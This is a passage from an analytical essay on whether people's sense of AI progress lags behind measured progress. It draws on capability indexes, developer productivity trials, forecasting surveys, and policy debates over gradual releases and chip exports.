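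If this is what happened, use should have grown much faster than ability, and there are signs that it did. *Near-daily AI use among US adults has more than doubled* (Edelman, 2026) reports that the share of American adults using AI at least six days a week rose from 8% in March 2026 to 19% in August. Inside OpenAI, the median researcher's daily use of coding agents rose by 62% between September and October 2026, to $2,400 at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours took seven months to double. Marketing could also explain part of the increase among American adults, and longer-running agents could explain part of the increase at OpenAI.

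METR's results give some support to the second explanation. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, twice that of GPT-5. That is a doubling in about 100 days, compared with a doubling time of 6.2 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so they should reflect a jump in coding agents better than an index that covers many subjects. But the interval around the Claude Opus 4.5 estimate is wide enough to include GPT-5's value.

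These results also complicate the threshold explanation. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks with 80% reliability only if they took a person 27 minutes or less, slightly below the 32 minutes it estimated for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which OpenAI released five days earlier. On this evidence, the new model could sometimes finish much longer jobs but was no more dependable on short ones. If there was a threshold, it was probably in the length of job worth attempting, not in reliability.

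### Whether the index missed an acceleration in 2026

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of "drastically faster" progress. That month GPT-6 Astra scored about 167 on the ECI, 17 points more than GPT-5 had scored 13 months earlier. That is about 16 points a year, almost the same rate as before.

The index covers models that outsiders can test, while Amodei, as the head of an AI company, also sees its unreleased models and knows how quickly its research is going, so he would see a real acceleration some months earlier. He also had reasons to emphasize it, since he was arguing for measures to control the pace. Outsiders have had one good opportunity to check. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR's staff examined internal data at Anthropic to judge how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted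 was open to several plausible interpretations, according to a German translation of its report in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (2026) on uncutnews.ch, a site that is otherwise a poor source. Researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine the evidence into a single picture.

Evidence from one field is clearer. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that the newest models were ahead of the earlier trend on its hacking tasks. Such a change could easily go unnoticed in an index that combines many abilities into one number. As a rough illustration, if a tenth of the index reflected such tasks and models began to improve at them twice as fast, the overall rate would rise from 14 points a year to 15.4, an increase well within the margin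 of error.

The hacking results show that the ECI can miss an acceleration in one area, but they don't show that it missed a general acceleration. Hacking, like programming, produces results that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning improves models most at this kind of work. A programmer or security researcher who felt that AI progress sped up sharply in 2026 could therefore have been right about her own work.

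### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

There is also good evidence that people can feel an improvement that isn't there. In a 2025 trial, METR had 16 experienced open-source developers complete 246 real tasks in projects they knew well, randomly allowing or forbidding AI on each task. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, the tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%.

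The developers had worked with the tools for hours and still got the direction of the effect wrong. Waiting for a model to finish may feel easier than typing, and a job that takes less effort can seem to take less time. The trial measured the benefit of AI at one moment, not the pace of its progress, but it weakens the evidence of programmers who infer progress from feeling more productive.

METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025 and reported in February 2026 that the results had changed direction. Developers from the original trial now took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result was statistically significant. METR thought the true benefit was probably greater, because developers' feelings about AI affected which tasks were measured. Between 30% and 50% of them said they were holding back some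 tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and these were presumably tasks on which they expected AI to help most.

The two studies are consistent with AI becoming much more useful to programmers during 2025, although their margins of error are wide enough that the change could also have been small. They suggest caution about how much it helps. OpenAI asked researchers in a survey what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. That is strong evidence that they like the agents, but much weaker evidence that the agents do 40% of a team's work.

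Some claims about late 2025 don't depend on estimates of time saved. It is easier to judge whether an agent finished a job that no earlier agent could than how many minutes it saved. Karpathy's remark was about what agents could finish, so METR's trial is only a limited reason to doubt it.

### When a sense of slowness had support

The writer Ramez Naam argued in September 2026 that the supposed explosion in AI capability was missing from real work. He read OpenAI's first published figures on its own research tasks as flat. OpenAI's later update doesn't support that reading for the year as a whole. Between March and October, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

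In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam claims that the length of tasks AI completes with 80% success at OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict. He attributes the difference to benchmark tasks being more clear-cut than the work in a real job.

A rough calculation shows that OpenAI's update and Naam's claim can both be right. It assumes that the odds of success fall by a constant factor each time a task doubles in length, and that the typical length is about three hours in the first group and just under six in the second.

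| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied task length at 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Implied task length at 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length doubles every five months at 50% success, close to the pace of METR's benchmark, but would take more than a year and a half to double at 80%. The last row extrapolates to tasks far shorter than those in the data, so the exact numbers are unreliable. METR's results for Claude Opus 4.5 show the same pattern, though, with the agent succeeding at longer jobs without becoming much more dependable. A manager who needs work she doesn't have to check would notice very little progress, and for her purposes that impression would be accurate.

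The kind of task matters at least as much as its length. OpenAI reports that its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing code for the systems that run finished models. Two researchers at the same company, working on different tasks, could therefore honestly give opposite accounts of how far AI has come.

Many people's workplaces have also changed slowly. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months on the same Census Bureau question. The models those firms used may have improved at 14 points a year, but nearly four in five firms were not using AI. An employee at one of the firms without AI who says it has changed little at work is describing her job accurately, whatever measurements of the models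 show.

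## Effects on forecasts and policy, and ways to correct for habituation

Someone who feels that AI has stalled will probably expect it to keep improving slowly. This feeling affects her forecast when she treats the gain from the latest release as the trend.

### The latest step and the two-year trend

Suppose that just after GPT-5's launch, two people forecast the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index 13 months later. The first knows that GPT-5 scored 2.9 points more than o3 and that OpenAI took 29 months to go from GPT-4 to GPT-5. If she expects GPT-6 to add another 2.9 points after another 29 months, she is forecasting a gain of 1.2 points a year. The second fits a straight line to the best score available in each month from August 2023 to August 2025, which rises by 13.3 points a year.

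The table applies these two rates, and three others based on the latest release, to GPT-5's score of 150. The last column shows when the best score would reach 180, an arbitrary target.

| Basis of the forecast | Points a year | Score in September 2026 | Reaches 180 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gain on o3, repeated every 29 months | 1.2 | 151 | 2050 |
| Gain on o3, over 113 days | 9.5 | 160 | October 2028 |
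| Gain on o3-pro, over 58 days (data to December 2025) | 7.9 | 159 | May 2029 |
| Gain on o3-pro, over 58 days (September 2026 data) | 15.7 | 167 | July 2027 |
| Line through two years of monthly best scores | 13.3 | 164 | November 2027 |

The best score in September 2026 was about 167, so the first forecaster was 16 points too low and the second about 3. The first correctly judged the size of the step but not how long it had taken. Dividing by the correct interval removes most of her error, but the result then depends heavily on which earlier model she picks and which edition of the index she uses. The o3-pro comparison gives exactly 167 only by luck, because 58 days are too few to measure a rate. The two-year line is much steadier, and a one-point error in GPT-5's score would change its slope by only about 0.1 points a year.

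Forecasts of dates magnify these differences, because the wait is the remaining distance divided by the pace, so halving the pace doubles the wait. The two-year line has its own weakness, because it responds slowly. If progress really had stopped in the spring of 2025, the line would have kept rising for many months.

People can also mistake a large recent step for the trend. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, gives two examples. Anthropic's revenue grew at an annualized 8,400% for five and a half months. At that rate, it would equal today's world GDP in early 2028. On Anthropic's internal version of the capabilities index, Claude Mythos Preview represented about six months of progress in three. Over the next two months, the pace seemed to return to its earlier level. Wiblin suspects that Anthropic had trained an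 unusually large model earlier than the trend implied, though he admits that two data points aren't enough to confirm this.

### Forecasts before and after GPT-5

*When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines its members' forecasts. It is about a milestone less demanding than AGI. After the summer of 2025, the median forecast moved to a later date.

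| Date of forecast | Median arrival date | Months away |
|---|---|---|
| 22 February 2025 | October 2027 | 32 |
| 18 July 2025 | May 2027 | 21 |
| 31 August 2025 | April 2027 | 20 |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | 24 |
| November 2025 | November 2027 | 24 |
| 26 July 2026 | August 2028 | 25 |

GPT-5 came out between the July and August readings, and over those six weeks the median moved 13 days *earlier*. It then moved later, and by October it was back within four days of Metaculus's figure for February.

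Much of the rest could be arithmetic. If $F(t)$ is the forecast probability that the system arrives by date $t$, and it has not arrived by date $s$, then a forecaster who has changed none of her other beliefs must move her median to the date $m$ at which

$$F(m) = \frac{1 + F(s)}{2}$$

At the end of August 2025, Metaculus members gave a 25% chance of arrival by 9 January 2026, 50% by April 2027 and 75% by June 2030. Once 9 January had passed without arrival, the median implied by these forecasts was the date to which they had given 62.5%, somewhere in the second half of 2028. The same calculation for late July 2026 gives a median in 2029. The actual median then was August 2028, so if anything the forecasters had come to expect faster progress than in August 2025.

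This is a rough estimate from three points on a curve. A one-in-four chance of arrival within just over four months also looks too high, and may come partly from members who hadn't revised old forecasts. But the calculation shows that the median can move later without anyone thinking AI has slowed down. Members could also vote on what might affect the date, but we can learn little about their reasons from the votes. In late October the leading entries on Anthony's (2020) question were a war over Taiwan, with 27 votes, and a joke about an AI at art school, with 22.

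Forecasters also had arguments for expecting slower progress. Over the course of 2025, Metaculus's date for a stronger form of AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. Wiblin's *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026) attributes the change in mood to what people learned about reasoning models. Training on mathematics and code had not made the models good at messier jobs such as booking a flight. Much of their improvement seemed to come from letting them reason for longer, and developers could not keep multiplying the reasoning time without far more chips. Reinforcement learning also turned out to need enormous amounts of computation relative to how much the models learned from it. A forecaster could accept these arguments without misjudging how much AI had improved that year. Wiblin was unsure of the argument, because whenever one method had run into diminishing returns,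 companies had found another. By July 2026 he thought that longer reasoning had mattered less than people believed.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, cut his probability that AI could fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought it plausible that METR's time horizon would already have reached eight hours, but GPT-5's was a little over two. He still estimated that the horizon was growing faster than before, doubling every 135 days in 2025 compared with every 185 in 2024.

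Greenblatt expected a doubling every 170 days at the time. Starting from METR's revised figure of 214 minutes for GPT-5, that would have given about nine hours by the end of March 2026, but METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview was 16 hours by then. He later raised his probability for the end of 2028 to a bit below 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. A reader had asked in 2025 whether he was updating too much on a single release. That was a good question in hindsight, but if he made a mistake, it can't have come from forgetting what older models were like.

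To find habituation in forecasts, researchers would have to ask forecasters both how much AI had improved over the past year and what they expected next. Forecasters who underestimated the past year's improvement and lengthened their timelines would be the likely cases of habituation. The Metaculus question doesn't cover past improvement.

### Experts who expected too little

Better evidence that informed people underestimate AI comes from a Forecasting Research Institute panel of AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, the panel forecast the best score on the hardest part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*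 concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The result rests on only 15 problems, as a reader pointed out, so 33% means five solved. A model that could solve 14% of such problems on average would get five or more about one time in 20. The reader added that the previous top four models had each solved one problem, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added only two that no model had solved before. Still, the institute had earlier found that experts and superforecasters also underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

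In another example, from spring 2026, panel members forecast the longest task that AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The median forecasts for experts, superforecasters and the public were all between three and four hours. The best result when the survey opened was an hour and a half, but before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

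Forecasts can be low and still be rising. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) compares the panel's ratings of AI's likely impact by 2040 from summer 2025 with those from April or May 2026. On the scale used, 7 is the technology of a decade, like credit cards, and 8 is the technology of a century, like electricity. Among the 264 people who answered both times, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. If GPT-5's reception lowered their expectations, the effect had disappeared within nine months.

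Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress, either. In late 2024 and early 2025, 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress, forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median answers with the outcomes.

| Measure | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
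| FrontierMath, mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The respondents overestimated one benchmark, underestimated two and were almost exactly right about the fourth. They did much worse on the last two rows, expecting about half of the companies' actual revenue and more than three times the actual level of public concern. The institute's panel and these respondents answered different questions, so we can't say which group did better, but people who follow AI closely don't necessarily lose track of its pace.

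### Gradual release as a safety policy

OpenAI's policy of iterative deployment relies on people noticing new releases, so frequent small releases are a problem for it if they go unnoticed. Sam Altman defended the policy in OpenAI's 2023 *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one". He argued that a gradual transition would give people, institutions and policymakers time to see what was happening, adapt the economy and write regulation while the stakes were still fairly low. It would also let developers learn from weaker systems and avoid having only one chance to get a powerful one right. He added that OpenAI would significantly change its plans if the harms of deployment, such as speeding up an unsafe race, came to outweigh the benefits.

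Garrison Lovely objects in Obsolete that the warnings have stopped working. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out within four months of each other and alarmed people enough that prominent researchers called for a six-month pause. The two releases also set expectations so high that the public and the press dismissed the smaller steps that followed. When GPT-5 came out, AI was more capable than ever, but the common reaction was that there was less to worry about.

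The release dates support Altman's claim about time. In December 2024, eight months before GPT-5, anyone willing to pay could already use o1, which achieved 69% of the index gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Had OpenAI held everything back for 29 months, nobody outside the company would have had those eight months. Lovely's claim is about whether people use that time. OpenAI itself, in *AI progress and recommendations*, describes the gap between how most people use AI and what AI can do as "immense". Most people could have learned about recent progress from the models available to them, but had not.

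Small steps can still provoke a response. In 2026, around two-thirds of Americans told pollsters that AI was developing too fast, and more than 1,350 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement calling for tools to manage the pace. We can't know whether people would have reacted sooner, or more wisely, to a few large releases. Releasing models gradually also doesn't change the overall speed of development. OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit* acknowledges this when it proposes an international organization that could slow frontier development so that society's defences keep up.

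Lovely argues that shifting baselines can also affect safety decisions. Before releasing open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and alter, OpenAI concluded that the models might marginally increase biological capabilities compared with other open models, but would not substantially advance the frontier. The baseline for this comparison rises whenever a more capable open model is released. Suppose a rule allowed any open model up to 3 index points better than the best one already available. Ten releases could then add 30 points without breaking the rule, and nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.

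A fixed threshold avoids the problem because it applies however small the latest improvement was, and OpenAI also has thresholds of this kind. Its 2023 safety framework defined a "high" level of biological and chemical risk partly by whether a model could help someone with basic training create a threat. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's models reached that level in 2025, which most of the 421 forecasters had thought unlikely.

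### GPT-5 and chip exports to China

Lovely also suggests that the reception of GPT-5 affected American policy. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, posted that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that predictions of catastrophic job losses were overhyped. Lovely writes that President Trump decided shortly afterwards to let Nvidia sell its H20 chip to China. The H20 is much weaker than Nvidia's best chips at training models but still very effective at running them.

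The administration reportedly cleared H20 sales in July 2025, before anyone outside OpenAI and its testers had used GPT-5. GPT-5's reception could therefore at most have influenced how officials carried out or defended the decision in August.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who opposes the exports, similarly concluded that GPT-5 could not have caused the policy as a whole. Sacks had argued since joining the administration that America should maximize its share of the chip market, and the deal to supply the United Arab Emirates also came before GPT-5.

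He still worried that a false impression of failure would lead to bad decisions later, and some evidence suggests that people in Washington had formed that impression. Dave Kasten, an AI safety advocate, wrote that many people there who barely used AI had asked him what would happen now that GPT-5 was a failure. A think-tank researcher told the Financial Times that the government was probably eager to export American AI because it had changed its view of how likely a sudden leap to AGI was. These remarks suggest that officials heard that AI progress had stalled and found the claim convenient, but they don't identify a decision that would have been different without it.

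### Old prompts and frozen models

The most direct way to check a feeling about progress is to give the same prompts to an old model and a new one. When Peter Gostev went back to the June 2023 version of GPT-4, it did worse than most people remember. It refused to draw a pelican on a bicycle in code, and none of the other code it wrote worked.

The choice of prompts can bias the comparison toward either model. Gostev was trying the kind of task people set in 2025, and they set those tasks because newer models could do them, so the old model was bound to look bad. Prompts saved from 2023 have the opposite bias, since people mostly kept asking for what GPT-4 did well, which leaves a new model little room to do better. A fair test would mix both kinds of prompt, hide which model wrote which answer and repeat each prompt several times. It also has to be run before the developer withdraws the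 old model.

When an old model is no longer available, old reviews of it can help correct for habituation. One of Mowshowitz's readers reread his 2023 article on GPT-4, which cited top marks in school-leaving exams as proof of the model's intelligence. By 2025, people were comparing models with people who have PhDs.

Frozen reference models can show whether a change in user ratings comes from the product or from the people judging it, as they did for the votes on Chatbot Arena. Chen and colleagues recommend asking on every comparison both which answer is better and whether each is acceptable, because rising standards mainly affect answers to the second question. A frozen model becomes less useful as a reference once people reject nearly all of its answers, because its rejection rate can't rise much further even if their standards do. Whoever runs the comparison then has to add a newer reference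 and use both for a while to link the old ratings to the new.

### Predictions with a date on them

A written prediction records what someone expected before they got used to the result. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) discusses forecasts of the year's progress in software engineering that its author published on 14 January 2026. About a month later, after joining METR, the author judged them "much too conservative". Without the written numbers, the author could easily have misremembered expecting roughly what happened.

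People who publish such reviews may be the ones with a surprise to report, so the 421 scored forecasts are better evidence than any one person's account. They also show that forecasts can miss progress that has already happened when they start from figures several months old. The survey supplied a revenue figure of $4.7 billion that was partly out of date, and the true total at the end of 2024 was nearer $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 3.4, which would give about $22 billion from the correct starting point. That closes only two-fifths of the gap between the forecast and the outcome. On SWE-bench Verified, some people reasoned from a best score of 55% when o3 had already reached 71.7%.

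Correctly predicting a benchmark score also does little to help people predict the consequences of AI progress. The same people who were nearly right about FrontierMath were far off on both revenue and public concern.

### Set intervals and old baselines

Comparing the best model with the best model from exactly a year earlier removes the effect of how often models are released. On 7 August 2025, the day GPT-5 came out, the best score on the index was 20 points higher than on the same day in 2024. It had risen by less than 4 points in the previous year. Anyone who made this comparison on launch day would have concluded that progress had sped up greatly.

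That would have been an overstatement, because the twelve months happened to include both o1-mini and o1. The gain measured a year later, 12.5 points, made progress look sharply slower, but it missed GPT-6 Astra, which raised the best score by another 4 or 5 points four weeks later. One-year comparisons depend on which releases fall just inside the interval. Repeating the comparison every month, or fitting a line as in the earlier example, reduces this effect.

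Comparisons over longer intervals can mislead in a different way. GPT-5's time horizon was 25 times as long as GPT-4's and about 900 times as long as GPT-3's. Both figures are correct, but someone who wants to impress an audience can cite the larger one without mentioning that it covers more than five years. Comparing with an old baseline also can't reveal a recent stall. If all progress had stopped with o3 in April 2025, a comparison with GPT-4 that August would still have shown a gain of almost 21 points. Defenders of GPT-5 who pointed to its lead over GPT-4 therefore refuted the claim that nothing had improved in two years, but not the claim that progress had recently slowed. Testing the second claim requires comparing progress over at least two intervals, such as the past year and the year before it.

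Yearly lists of new AI capabilities make it easier to compare old and new systems, but like the graphs that show only whether a lake froze, they can make steady change look sudden.

### Measures with room at the top

Even new benchmarks can saturate within a year. In September 2025, OpenAI published GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 professions, on which the best models beat experienced professionals about 40% of the time. By July 2026, according to Wiblin, graders preferred the professional's answer to Claude Fable 5's less than 5% of the time. Part of the change may be due to a switch from human graders to AI models.

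Some forecasters turned to METR's time horizon at 80% success because it was further from its measurement ceiling than the one at 50%. But *My picture of the present in AI* predicts that niche tasks unrepresentative of software engineering will increasingly determine the 80% score, so it could lose its meaning before it reaches that ceiling.

A test scored in money has no maximum score. In Vending-Bench 2, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine business. Over a year, the best models' final balances rose from about $1,000 to about $10,000, while the test's creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. However, some recent models earned less than their predecessors because their developers had trained them to behave more ethically. The most profitable strategy is also strange, as it involves persuading suppliers to give away stock almost for free.

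The company Andon Labs gave AI models a harder test by putting them in charge of real businesses, a café in Stockholm and a shop in San Francisco. The AI running the café hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but the café's bank balance fell from $18,000 to $2,000 in two months. The shop's balance fell from $94,000 to $64,000 in about three months, mostly because of the rent.
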